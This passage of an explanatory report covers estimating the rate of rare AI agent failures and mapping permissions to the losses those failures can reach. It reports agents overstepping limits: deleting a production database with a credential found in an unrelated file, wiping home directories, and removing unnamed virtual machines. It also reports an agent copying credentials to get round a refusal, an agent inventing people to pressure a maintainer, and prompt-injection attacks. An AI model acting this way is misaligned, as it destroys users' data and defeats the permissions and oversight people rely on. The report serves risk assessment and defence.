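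The method assumes that the deployment will receive the same kinds of queries as the sample contains, but more of them. Schwarzer and Niekum tested it on real user prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic, and scored each prompt by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose for its large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

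They trace the error to several causes. Random variation in the ten highest scores usually makes the forecast somewhat too high. If the real tail bends away from the line, the forecast can be too high or too low. If the sample lacks a rare kind of input, the forecast will be too low, which is the error that matters most for safety. For example, if no task in the firm's sample involves pruning a live database, a line fitted to the other tasks won't predict what the agent does when it gets such a task.

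The number of runs required is another obstacle for an agent. Measuring 1,000 tasks with 100 runs each would take the firm 100,000 runs, or five years' worth, and 100 runs per task cannot measure a probability far below 1%. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided repeated runs by reading the probability of one fixed piece of text directly from the model. An agent can reach a deletion after dozens of steps and in many different ways, so the firm has no single text whose probability it could look up.

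### Training a model so that forecasts work

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its risk in deployment can be forecast more accurately. They repeatedly split a large set of tasks at random into a small sample and a large simulated deployment. They forecast the highest risk in the deployment from the sample, measure the error, and adjust the model to reduce it.

Training a model to be easier to forecast can backfire, because the model can become more predictable by becoming uniformly bad. In an early version, the forecast error fell sharply while the highest chance of failure on new tasks rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore lets each task's score influence the training only when that would lower the score.

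One test used a password game, in which a model must keep a secret from users who try to extract it. A small fraction of the prompts were strong attacks, so a sample of 44 prompts usually included none, while a deployment of 891 usually included at least one. Training the model to make the forecasts more accurate cut their squared error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks far less likely. Training that only lowered the risk cut the error by a factor of less than 6. In a second test, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps. The forecast training cut the error by a factor of 14, but training the agent to do the task better cut it by a factor of 15. The forecast training had no clear advantage until the forecasts were also corrected for their remaining bias.

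The largest model in the experiments had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the training needs risk scores for as many tasks as the simulated deployment contains. A developer has to do this training, because a firm that rents its model cannot retrain it. If the method works on larger models, though, customers could learn more from small pilots.

### Sampling from a deliberately less aligned copy

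Other methods estimate the failure rate for a single prompt, so only the model's random choices vary. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling, an old statistical technique that samples from a distorted system and then corrects for the distortion.

1. They fix the prompt and define the failure as a yes-or-no property of the output.
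2. They adjust a copy of the model so that it fails more often. Because failures are too rare at first to learn from, a related signal guides the training, such as the probability of a word that the failure requires.
3. A penalty keeps the copy from drifting too far from the original.
4. They sample N outputs from the copy and check each for the failure.
5. They weight each failing output y by p(y)/q(y), where p is its probability under the original model and q its probability under the copy.

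The estimate is the sum of the weights divided by N:

estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ p(y)/q(y), summed over the failing outputs

Suppose the failure is one particular output, with a probability of one in a million in the original and one in ten in the copy. Each occurrence has a weight of 0.00001. If 100 of 1,000 outputs from the copy fail, the estimate is 100 × 0.00001 ÷ 1,000, which equals the original's probability of one in a million.

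Yang and colleagues tested 319 events, with probabilities down to one in a billion, on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. They mostly used the appearance of a chosen word as the event, because they could work out its true probability independently. For one group of events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, about 1,100 samples were enough to estimate the true probability to within a factor of ten 95% of the time. Plain counting would have needed about 92 million samples. Even with the training of the copy included, the method was more than 800 times as efficient.

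The gains shrank when the event required three words in any order. For the rarest such event, the method still used 11 times less compute than counting, but for the most common, with a probability of about 0.7%, training the copy made it use about 150 times more. The method is therefore worth using only for very rare failures.

The method's main weakness is that the copy may learn one way of failing and neglect others that the original model uses more often. For example, it might learn to delete files through the shell, while most of the original's deletions happen through database scripts. The neglected failures then seldom appear in the sample, so the estimate will usually be too low, even though the weights can look stable. Yang and colleagues point out that the observed weights cannot prove that the copy has found every way of failing.

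Long runs make the problem worse because an output's weight is the product of one factor per token. The outputs in these tests had at most 50 tokens, whereas a coding agent may write thousands in a run. Yang and colleagues cite the deletion of a production database as a reason for their work, but they have not yet estimated the rate of any similar failure.

### Amplifying a failure and reading back

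Reichherzer and colleagues also measure a failure where it is common, but they make it common by reversing safety training. Their method, ALE, needs an earlier version of a model and a later one that has learned to avoid the failure. The difference between the two shows which direction leads away from the failure, so moving in the opposite direction should make the failure more frequent.

In the main example, the model has to write code that compares two secret tokens. It fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, because the time the test takes to run can reveal information about the secret. Two thousand attempts typically produce no failure in either version.

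1. **Amplify.** For each possible next token, they take the difference between its log-probabilities in the earlier and later versions. They multiply that difference by a number α and add it to the earlier version's log-probability. Setting α to −1 reproduces the later, safer version, 0 reproduces the earlier one, and positive values go beyond it.
2. **Locate.** They try a range of values of α and measure how far the outputs have moved from those of the earlier version. Nobody has to check these outputs for failures. From the movement, they choose a value, α\*, at which failures should be common but the logarithm of the failure rate should still be rising in a straight line.
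3. **Estimate.** They draw 1,024 outputs at α\* and count the failures. The token probabilities of the failing outputs show how quickly failures become more likely as α rises, which gives the slope s of the line. They then follow the line back to the version they care about.

If P\* is the failure rate at α\*, the estimate for any other value β is:

P(β) = P\* × exp[(β − α\*) × s]

In the secret-token example, 124 of the 1,024 outputs failed at α\* = 4.5, a rate of 12%. With a slope of 1.5, chosen for illustration, the estimate for the safer version would be 0.12 × exp(−5.5 × 1.5), or about 1 in 32,000. A slope 10% steeper would give about 1 in 72,000, so a small error in the slope can change the estimate greatly when the line is extrapolated far.

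Despite this, 37 of 41 estimates came within a factor of three of the rates that Reichherzer and colleagues had obtained by direct counting, which can take hundreds of thousands of outputs. The lowest rates were a few in 100,000. The two largest errors were one estimate five times too high and one about eight times too low.

Importance sampling can also estimate the rate from the same outputs, but its accuracy depends on how many forms of failure they cover. In one coding task, none of the programs in the reference set of failures appeared among the amplified outputs. Importance sampling gave a rate 77 times too low, while the line gave one 1.3 times too high. When the amplified outputs included nearly all the known forms of failure, importance sampling was usually more accurate than the line. An evaluator can't know the coverage in advance, so a large gap between the two estimates is best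 treated as a warning that the outputs may have missed some forms of failure.

All the evidence for ALE comes from one model, Qwen3-8B, writing short pieces of code from fixed prompts. The method also needs the token probabilities of both versions. Developers have these, as do auditors of openly released models, but a firm that rents a model usually does not.

| Method | What it estimates | What it requires |
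|---|---|---|
| Counting | The average rate over the firm's own runs | A record of enough runs |
| Extrapolation (Jones and colleagues) | The risk over a stream of varied tasks | A failure probability for each task in a sample |
| Less aligned copy (Yang and colleagues) | The rate for one prompt | The model's weights, and a signal related to the failure |
| ALE (Reichherzer and colleagues) | The rate for one prompt, in the tests so far | Token probabilities from two versions of the model |

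A developer could estimate the failure rate for a typical prompt of each kind of task. The firm could then weight those rates by its own mix of tasks, since the rate for one prompt is not the rate for its whole deployment. Deployment simulation comes closer to measuring what the firm needs, but it too misses very rare failures.

### A range for the firm

For now, the invented firm has to combine its clean pilot with judgement. It assumes that the agent deletes data the firm wanted to keep in somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 runs, with 1 in 10,000 as the middle value. That means 0.2 to 20 deletions a year, with 2 in the middle. This range is an assumption, but the firm can give reasons for it:

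- The upper end is a little below the 1 in 667 that the pilot allows.
- The middle is close to the 1.6 in 10,000 that came from model A's rates and a 3% share of clean-up work.
- The lower end equals model A's rate in routine edits, so the truth could be that low only if clean-up work added almost nothing.

New runs will narrow the range. The table gives the chance of each result in the next 20,000 runs, assuming the runs are independent and the firm finds every deletion.

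| Deletions found | If the rate is 1 in 1,000 | If it is 1 in 10,000 | If it is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 2 in a billion | 13.5% | 81.9% |
| One or two | less than 1 in a million | 54.1% | 18.0% |
| Three or more | almost certain | 32.3% | 0.1% |

The highest rate, 1 in 1,000, is the easiest to test. At that rate, another 3,000 runs would have a 95% chance of including at least one deletion, so two months without one would be good evidence against it. Telling 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000 takes much longer. A year without a deletion would be six times as likely at 1 in 100,000 as at 1 in 10,000, which is suggestive but far from conclusive. If the firm found two deletions that year instead, a 95% interval for the rate, based on that year alone, would run from about 1 in 83,000 to 1 in 2,800.

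The firm can also follow Kaplan's advice and assign probabilities to the possible rates. Suppose it gives 25% to a rate of 1 in 1,000, 50% to 1 in 10,000 and 25% to 1 in 100,000. It should then expect about six deletions a year, three times the number expected at the middle rate, because the 25% chance of the highest rate contributes five of the six. After a year without deletions, the probabilities would change to almost 0%, 25% and 75%, and the expected number would fall to about 0.65 a year.

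These updates hold only while the deployment stays the same. If the vendor replaces the model, or the firm starts giving the agent riskier tasks, the old runs become weaker evidence and the range should widen again. The firm could repeat the pilot on disposable copies before the changed agent touches live data. With 2,000 runs, it would again have an 86% chance of seeing at least one failure if the true rate is 1 in 1,000, but only an 18% chance if the rate is 1 in 10,000.

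## How do permissions decide what a failure can reach?

The invented firm expects between 0.2 and 20 unwanted deletions a year, but that range doesn't show how much damage each one would do. A stray delete command destroys only what the agent's credentials allow it to delete, and the firm loses only what it can't restore. The firm can work out both before the agent starts, without predicting how the agent will behave.

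### The parts of a permission

Access to a database can mean permission to read it, change it or delete it. An agent that can only read customer records can't destroy them, but it may still copy them somewhere they shouldn't be. An agent with write permission can destroy a file's contents without deleting the file, by overwriting it with an empty one. Withholding delete permission from that agent therefore protects little unless the system keeps old versions.

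The same operation does very different damage on different systems. Emptying a test database of made-up records may do no harm, while emptying the production database (the live one that customers depend on) stops the business.

An agent often has ways into a system besides its own account. Programs use credentials, such as passwords, keys and tokens (long strings of characters that work much like passwords), to prove that they are allowed to use a service. An agent that runs on a developer's computer can often use the developer's credentials too, because it can open the files that hold them. It also needs network access to use them. For example, it can't use a password for an outside database if its machine can't connect to that database.

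A spending limit has to cover total spending as well as each purchase. Suppose the firm lets its agent rent computing power and sets a limit of $100 per purchase. An agent stuck in a loop that spends $100 every minute could spend $48,000 in an eight-hour day. A daily limit of $500 would stop it after five purchases. But if the agent can start other agents, each with its own daily limit, ten of them could spend $5,000 a day. These figures are invented, like all the firm's figures below.

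Permissions often put no limit on how fast an agent may act, and speed alone can cause harm. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agent security, reconstructs a case from December 2025 involving the Doubao AI Phone, whose built-in agent could tap the screen for its user. When users asked it to buy tickets in a rush sale, the agent had permission for every tap, but it tapped far faster than a person can. Services such as WeChat and Alipay reportedly flagged the users as bots and froze their accounts.

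The loss also depends on whether people can undo an action and how soon they notice the problem. Suppose the firm's agent leaves a faulty script running that deletes one customer record every ten seconds. The script will have deleted 720 records after two hours, and 21,600 if it starts on a Friday evening and nobody checks for 60 hours. A backup made before the deletion helps only if the firm still has it when someone notices. If the firm keeps each nightly backup for seven days and discovers a deletion after ten, none of the remaining backups will contain the deleted records.

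### Mapping what the agent can reach

These parts interact, so a firm that checks them one at a time can miss a route to the database. It can find such routes by drawing a map.

1. List every account, credential and resource that the agent might touch, including machines, code repositories, databases, backups, email and payment services.
2. Draw an arrow from A to B wherever access to A gives access to B, and label it with what it allows: read, write, delete, send or spend. A file that contains a database password gets an arrow to that database.
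3. Start at the agent's account and follow every arrow, then every arrow from the places just reached, until nothing new turns up.
4. For each resource reached, write down the loss if the agent deletes or exposes it, and the time it would take to recover.

Step 3 is a reachability search. Let S₀ contain only the agent's account. Each round then adds whatever the current members lead to:

S₍ₖ₊₁₎ = Sₖ ∪ {everything with an arrow from a member of Sₖ}

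The search ends when a round adds nothing new, which must eventually happen because the list is finite. A short program can run the search over thousands of resources.

The labels matter because an arrow that allows only reading can lead to one that allows deleting. For example, if an agent can read a settings file that contains the administrator's password, it can log in as the administrator. An agent with a "read-only" account can therefore still damage data if it can read a working credential for an account with write access and connect to the system that the credential opens.

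Losing two resources together can do more harm than the sum of their separate losses in step 4. If the agent deletes the database but a backup survives, the firm has an outage and loses the changes made since the last backup. Deleting only the backup does very little harm, as long as someone notices and makes another. Deleting both may end the business. The firm therefore has to check whether the agent can reach both a resource and its backup, and record the combined loss if it can.

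A map of this kind also avoids an objection from Shi and colleagues, who prove that no program can examine an arbitrary agent in advance and always decide correctly whether it will ever break a given set of permissions. Their proof uses an agent with instructions to simulate another program and to run a forbidden delete command only if that program stops. Anyone who could always predict whether such an agent will run the command could also predict whether any program will stop, and mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no general method can do this.

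Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody can quantify an agent's risk in advance, but their proof shows only that no method can give the right yes-or-no answer for every possible agent and input. The firm can still estimate how often its own agent fails, as it did with its pilot, and cap the possible loss. If the agent has no way to reach the database, it can't delete it, whatever program it simulates.

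### The firm under three permission sets

The firm is considering three sets of permissions for its coding agent.

| Permission set (invented figures) | What the agent can delete | Loss | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Nothing | $0 | None |
| Write access to a restorable branch | One branch of the code | $2,000 | Two to three working days |
| Production credentials, no separate backup | The customer database and its backups | $1,500,000 | Six weeks, if at all |

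With the read-only set, the agent works on a machine that stores no credentials and whose only outside connection is to the model. It can read the code and propose a change as text, which a developer then applies. The search in step 3 goes no further than the code, and the agent can't delete anything.

With the second set of permissions, the agent can write to a branch, a separate line of changes within a code repository. Each evening the firm saves a copy of the branch under an account the agent can't use. At worst, the agent wipes out a day's work by several developers. Restoring the branch takes two hours and redoing the work takes 18, which comes to $2,000 at $100 an hour.

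The third set of permissions gives the agent the credentials for the production database. The backups are in the same account, so the same credentials can delete them. The firm estimates the loss at $600,000 in revenue during six weeks of rebuilding, $500,000 in refunds and penalties, and $400,000 for staff and outside specialists. This total of $1.5 million replaces the earlier figure of $1 million for losing the database, a figure chosen only to make two products equal.

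Most of the $1.5 million depends on the firm having no separate backup. If the firm kept a recent copy under an account that the agent's credentials couldn't open, the agent could still delete the database, but the firm would resume operating once it restored the copy.

The map needs one more arrow under the first two sets, because code that the agent writes eventually runs in production. A faulty change could delete live data weeks after the run has ended, and the firm relies on a colleague's review to stop such changes. The losses of $0 and $2,000 cover what the agent can delete during a run. They hold for the whole deployment only if the review stops faulty changes.

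If the firm chooses branch access but overlooks the old database password on the agent's machine, the search goes from the agent's account to the machine, to a settings file, and then to the database and its backups. The reachable loss is then 750 times higher than the firm believes.

### How a token for web domains deleted a database

A forgotten credential played the same part in a well-documented deletion in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car-rental companies. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, founder Jer Crane reports that an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and the backups attached to the same storage volume.

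Nobody had told the agent to delete anything. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database, and writes that the agent treated the deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. The agent needed a credential to delete the data, and found a token in a file that had nothing to do with its task. In a passage reproduced in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, Crane explains that PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains and had no idea that it could also delete storage volumes. The token's effective permission covered everything in the account, well beyond its declared permission to manage domains.

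Railway did offer narrower tokens. Abdelwahab lists four levels of access:

- an account token, which opens everything the user can reach
- a workspace token, which opens one team's area
- a project token, which the user can restrict further to one environment, such as a test copy
- access through a login screen, where the user grants specific permissions to an outside application

PocketOS had an account token, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's set-up screens did not make the choice obvious. But as he describes them, the first three levels change which systems a token can reach, not what it can do there. A token limited to a test environment could not have reached the production database, but one limited to the production project might still have been able to delete it, because the same token would have allowed both managing domains and deleting volumes.

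Whether the deletion could be undone depended on the route. Users who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. The agent used the programming interface, which deleted the volume immediately, with no undo option. A firm that had tested undo on the website would have wrongly concluded that it could reverse its agent's deletions, so the map needs a separate arrow for each route to a resource.

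Early replies from Railway suggested that neither the database nor any backup was recoverable, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), but Railway then restored the data, apparently in full. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disasters. He has an interest in defending his employer, but Crane himself announced the recovery. A copy the agent could not reach limited the damage, though Crane could hardly have counted on it in a risk estimate if he did not know that it would work.

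Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. The delay should be long enough to save a database whose loss customers notice within minutes, but it is shorter than a weekend. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive at six on a Friday evening, the deletion becomes permanent on Sunday evening, before anyone is back at work.

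### Files and machines that nobody had named

*OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases* (The Indian Express, 2026) describes users' reports of similar losses soon after the model's release in July 2026, in some cases without any hidden credential. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, said the model had deleted almost all the files on his Mac, and the developer Bruno Lemos said it had deleted his whole production database. Another developer, Joey Kudish, also reported losing files but expected to be fine because he had backups. The newspaper cautioned that these reports were not statistically reliable evidence that the model was at fault.

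OpenAI then investigated a handful of cases, and Willison (2026) quotes the explanation by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux. On many computers, the $HOME setting holds the location of the user's home directory, where most personal files are. The model tried to point this setting to a temporary directory, but made a mistake and deleted the real home directory instead. This happened most often when users had turned on full-access mode without a sandbox (an enclosed area that limits which files a program can touch) and without automatic review of commands.

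In full-access mode, the declared permissions include every file the user can delete, so the gap is between those permissions and what the task needs. Fixing a bug in one project doesn't require permission to delete family photographs. A sandbox can keep the home directory out of reach if the model confuses two directories and tries to delete the wrong one, though it doesn't make that mistake less likely. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI called such deletions extremely rare, said they should not happen even in full-access mode, and began steering developers towards safer permission modes.

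A user's instructions can also be much narrower than the account's permissions. In one case that OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.6 card, the user had authorised the deletion of virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. Sol could not find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It killed active processes and forcibly removed working copies of code, and later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost. The card describes a destructive clean-up of the machines, so the machines themselves may have survived. The credentials did not restrict Sol to the three machines the user had named. If they had, the same mistake would have produced an error message.

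Another case in the card shows that an agent can make the map out of date while it works. A job on a remote machine could not read its files in cloud storage. The user had asked Sol to keep the job running, so it searched hidden credential stores on the local machine, copied an access-token file and two others to the remote machine, and restarted the job. Unless somebody removes the copies, every agent that later uses the remote machine can inherit them.

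### What "Allow Always" allowed

Muse, a personal assistant that Meta released in the US on 22 September 2026, needed only permission to send messages to cause trouble. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, used it to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, says the agent agreed a price with a buyer and gave him Robb's address. The buyer arrived with his wife and daughter. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* adds that he reached the building at about 9:15 pm, received an automatic reply saying that Robb was there, and left at 9:38 pm. Robb learned of the sale only later that night.

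Robb first said he had never approved any of this. After going through the records with Meta's staff, he added that Muse had asked whether it could message buyers once or always, and that he had chosen "Allow Always" (SMARTmania, *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, 2026). The messages followed a template that included the pickup address, which he had entered himself. He had still expected Muse to ask him before accepting an offer. Meta found no breach of its privacy settings and, according to Robb, promised to explain the permission more clearly.

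The permission was named after a channel, but a message sent through it can disclose an address, accept an offer or promise that somebody is at home. According to Mint, Meta says Muse needs permission for sensitive actions such as sending email or making purchases. That safeguard does little once a user has given standing permission, and a rule about purchases does not cover a sale. A spending limit would not have helped either, because Muse was not spending anything. On the map, the firm should label each arrow with what the agent can cause through a tool, which may be much more than the tool's name suggests.

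It is debatable whether this was misbehaviour, because Robb's setting allowed the messages but Muse went further than he believed he had agreed to. An evaluator who counts such failures has to choose whether to judge them by the setting or by the user's understanding of it. That choice doesn't change the impact, since the buyer waited outside either way.

### Scores for reach

A firm with hundreds of tools may not have time to estimate a loss for every action. Shi and colleagues propose a quicker score for the harm that an action could do:

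R = max(confidentiality, irreversibility, scope)

Confidentiality measures how sensitive the data is. Irreversibility measures how hard it is to return the system to its earlier state, so sending an email scores high and reading a file scores low. Scope measures how far the effects spread, from a single user's session to a system that many customers share. Shi and colleagues deliberately leave likelihood out of the score. They then compare the score with a measure of how far the agent can be trusted at that moment, to adjust access during a run.

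Applied to the firm, with invented scores from 0 to 1, the formula gives the following results.

| Action | Confidentiality | Irreversibility | Scope | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the customer database | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.40 |
| Overwrite the restorable branch | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| Delete the database and its backups | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.67 |

Taking the maximum score rather than the average keeps low scores from hiding one serious danger. For example, reading the customer database changes nothing, so it can look fairly safe on average, but a leak of the records could be disastrous. But the maximum is the same whether an action scores 0.9 on one measure or on all three.

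The scale also understates how much the losses differ. Deleting the database scores five times as high as overwriting the branch, but the firm estimates that the loss would be 750 times as large. The firm can use the score to decide which actions need a closer look, but it needs dollar amounts to calculate an expected loss.

Researchers have measured scope in several ways, which can give different results. Some studies in the survey count every resource that an account can reach in a graph of permissions, as step 3 of the map does. Another counts the resources that the agent believes it has authority over, based on its current context (the text available to the model). Before the PocketOS agent went looking for a token, it presumably had no sign of one in its context, so this second measure would have been too low until shortly before the deletion. The graph count would have been right if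 someone had known what the token could do.

### Tools, permissions and loss of control

Research on loss of control, where people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system, also treats permissions as a main source of risk. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, recommend managing a system's deployment context, affordances and permissions. They chose these because researchers still understand too little about how a model's abilities and tendencies contribute to loss of control. Like the map, their approach covers what a failure could do, and they don't estimate how likely their scenarios are.

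An affordance is a resource or opportunity through which a system can affect the world, and a permission is an authorisation to use it. For the firm's agent, the shell is an affordance, and the right to use it on one branch is a permission. The distinction is useful because the firm can reduce either. Stix and colleagues advise asking whether the task needs the affordance at all, and then considering every action it makes possible. For a shell, those actions include almost anything a program can do under the agent's account. If the firm replaces the shell with a tool that only runs the tests, very few actions remain, even if the account's permissions stay the same.

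Stix and colleagues rank outcomes by severity (how many people they affect and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Their lowest category, "deviation", covers everything below the economic threshold that American agencies use for national-level events. These categories are too coarse for a single company, because the loss of the firm's database would fall into the same one as a lost branch or a missed keyboard sale. Persistence is still worth recording on the firm's map, because a deletion that someone can stop halfway does less damage than one nobody can stop.

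They also expect that future, highly advanced systems might manipulate users into granting them more affordances and permissions. The people who can grant the agent more access therefore belong on the map, with an arrow from the agent to anyone it can message. The agent at AISI that invented people to pressure a software maintainer was already trying a similar route.

### Least privilege and what it costs

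The usual remedy is the principle of least privilege, a long-established rule in computer security that gives each account only the permissions its task requires. Stix and colleagues recommend it for AI systems but also advise weighing the benefits of broader permissions against the risks, because restricting an agent makes it less useful.

Some restrictions cost the firm much more than others, as its three permission sets show. Suppose that under the read-only set a developer spends six minutes per run copying the agent's proposed change into the code. Over 20,000 runs a year, this takes 2,000 hours, or $200,000 at $100 an hour. Giving the agent write access to the branch removes nearly all of that cost. Production credentials would help only with runs that need live data. If that is 2% of runs, or 400, and a developer needs half an hour to do each by hand, withholding the credentials costs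 another $20,000 a year. Under these assumptions, withholding production credentials costs a tenth as much as withholding write access, and it keeps a far larger loss out of the agent's reach.

Narrow permissions also take effort to set up, and people tend to avoid it. Abdelwahab admits that the easiest way through Railway's set-up produced a token with more access than the work required. Robb chose "Allow Always" instead of granting permission once. If a firm makes its developers approve every command, they may switch to full-access mode, which gives the agent more reach than a moderate restriction they would have been willing to keep.

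Some restrictions add little burden once they are in place. Railway offers a connection for AI tools that issues short-lived tokens, limits them to the projects the user selects and does not store them on disk. An agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to use, and an old account token in a forgotten file still works. Abdelwahab's claim that the connection's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong.

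Forgotten credentials matter more as other restrictions get tighter, because every permission the firm withholds is an obstacle the agent may try to get around, as Sol often did in OpenAI's tests. If the firm takes away the agent's database access but leaves the old password on the machine, it may give the agent a reason to search for the password. The firm should delete the password first, then log in with the agent's account and try to delete a dummy table. It needs this test because its documents would show no route to the database whether or not the password was still there.

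## How are likelihood and reachable impact combined?

The invented firm has a range for how often its agent attempts an unwanted deletion, and an estimate of how much a deletion could destroy under each permission set. Multiplying the two gives an expected annual loss in dollars for each permission set. This calculation depends on several assumptions that an agent's behaviour can violate.

### The expected-loss formula

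The formula adds up the losses from every kind of failure on the firm's list:

yearly expected loss = runs per year × the sum, over kinds of failure, of (chance the agent attempts it in a run) × (chance the attempt goes through) × (loss within reach)

With N runs a year, and a, g and L for the three terms in brackets, this is:

E = N × (a₁g₁L₁ + a₂g₂L₂ + …)

The firm starts with deletions, using a rate of 1 in 10,000 runs, the middle of the range it settled on after its pilot. That means two attempts a year. Nothing in the pilot would have blocked a deletion, so the firm can treat this as a rate of attempts. The losses come from its map of what the agent can reach. In the last row, a person reads every delete command before it runs and refuses nine in ten of the unwanted ones.

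| Permission set (invented figures) | Attempts a year | Chance each goes through | Loss within reach | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | 2 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Write access to a restorable branch | 2 | 1 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Production credentials, no separate backup | 2 | 1 | $1,500,000 | $3,000,000 |
| The same credentials with an approval step | 2 | 0.1 | $1,500,000 | $300,000 |

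Other kinds of failure add to these totals. Suppose one run in 100,000 produces a code change that would wipe the database and its backups once it goes live, and reviewers miss one such change in 50. That adds 0.2 × 0.02 × $1,500,000, or $6,000 a year, under every permission set, so even the read-only agent carries some risk. This is more than the branch deletions cost.

Security analysts use much the same structure in FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), which estimates risks to information systems in monetary terms. The FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* multiplies the frequency of loss events by the size of each loss. In the firm's formula, N × a × g is the frequency and L is the size.

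### A ranking that survives a hundredfold uncertainty

The firm's estimate of 1 in 10,000 is uncertain, with a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, so the firm repeats the calculation at both ends.

| Permission set | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Restorable branch | $400 | $4,000 | $40,000 |
| Production with approval | $30,000 | $300,000 | $3,000,000 |
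| Production | $300,000 | $3,000,000 | $30,000,000 |

Branch access costs at most $40,000 a year, while production credentials without approval cost at least $300,000. This ranking holds because the two losses differ by a factor of 750, while the likelihood is uncertain only by a factor of 100. It would still hold if the estimated losses were off by less than a factor of 7.5.

The approval step narrows the gap to a factor of 75, so the range for production with approval overlaps the range for the branch. If the agent attempts deletions equally often under both sets of permissions, production with approval is still 75 times as costly. If the attempt rates could differ, the firm can no longer be sure which is worse.

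The clear result for production also assumes that every stray deletion hits the most valuable thing in reach. Most would probably hit something smaller. If only one attempt in 200 hit the database, the firm would lose it once a century on average, and the expected loss from this would fall to $15,000 a year. At the lowest attempt rate it would be $1,500, well below the branch's maximum of $40,000. Production access would still be worse than branch access at any given attempt rate, because the agent could do everything it can do with branch access and more, but the firm could no longer ignore its uncertainty about the rate.

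The $30 million in the last column is also unrealistic, because it would take 20 database losses in a year, each needing six weeks of rebuilding. A sensible firm would withdraw the agent after the first loss. If it does, the expected loss is the chance of at least one deletion times $1.5 million, or about $272,000 at the lowest rate and just under $1.5 million at the highest. Production access still costs far more than the branch.

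### Permissions that change the likelihood

For convenience, the tables use the same attempt rate for every permission set, but the rate probably varies with permissions. An agent with production credentials works among live database tables, so it has more chances to mistake one for another. If it lacks those credentials, it is refused access and may look for a workaround, as Sol often did in OpenAI's tests.

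Suppose the firm grants only branch access but leaves the old database password on the machine. The agent meets a refusal in 1% of its runs, or 200 a year. It finds and uses the password in one in ten of those runs, and one in 1,000 of the sessions where it does so ends with the loss of the database and its backups. The expected loss is 0.02 databases a year, or $30,000, compared with the $4,000 the firm had calculated for branch access.

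Narrower permissions can also make a failure less likely. The FAIR Institute describes a marketing agent that reads a customer database and produces an internal list. The agent reads nothing from outside and can't send anything, so a hostile web page can't influence it. The remaining threat is an employee who asks for data they shouldn't see. Limiting the agent to part of the database also caps the loss, which the Institute puts at $200,000. An analyst who lowered the loss but not the frequency would overstate the risk.

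The repair is to make every term depend on the permission set P:

E(P) = N × (a₁(P)g₁(P)L₁(P) + a₂(P)g₂(P)L₂(P) + …)

The firm can estimate a(P) by running a separate pilot for each set. The disposable copies should have the same restrictions as the real systems, so that the pilot can show what the agent does after a refusal. They should also contain dummy credentials wherever someone might have left real ones.

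The chance that an unwanted command goes through also depends on how many times the agent tries. If the reviewer refuses nine in ten unwanted commands and judges each request independently, an agent that tries three times has a 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, chance of getting at least one through. The expected loss with approval then rises from $300,000 to about $813,000. The chance would be lower if the reviewer remembered the first refusal, and higher if the reviewer approved 80 runs' worth of commands a day without reading them.

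### Attackers and the costliest target

An accidental deletion hits whatever the agent happens to be working on, whereas an attacker who controls the agent through a prompt injection can choose the target. Suppose 99% of accidental deletions under production credentials hit the branch and 1% hit the database with its backups. The average accident costs:

0.99 × $2,000 + 0.01 × $1,500,000 = $16,980

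An attacker who wants to do damage targets the database, causing a loss of $1.5 million, which is 88 times the average loss from accidents. Multiplying the success rate of attacks by the average accident loss would therefore greatly underestimate the expected loss from attacks.

Attackers also respond to safeguards. If half of all accidental deletions happen through the shell, removing the shell should roughly halve them. But an attacker who loses the shell may use a database script instead. Kovrr sells risk-quantification software and, to its credit, acknowledges in *What to Require Before Trusting an Agent Risk Figure* (2026) that no method can anticipate how attackers will adapt, since analysts estimate frequency from past events.

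The firm can treat attacks as separate scenarios, each with an attacker, a channel, a target and a number of attempts. It has no record of past attacks to calculate their frequency. In such cases, Kovrr recommends running the calculation at plausible extremes and reporting the range. Suppose the firm faces a serious attack between once a decade and once a year. It uses the Gray Swan results for 15 attempts as the chance of success, which are 2% for Opus 5 and 20% for Sol. The expected loss is then between $3,000 and $300,000 a year. The frequency of attacks and the choice of model each contribute a factor of ten to this range.

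Removing a route altogether is more reliable than lowering an estimate. The FAIR Institute recommends a rule of thumb from Meta, the "Rule of Two", under which an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy content, such as public web pages
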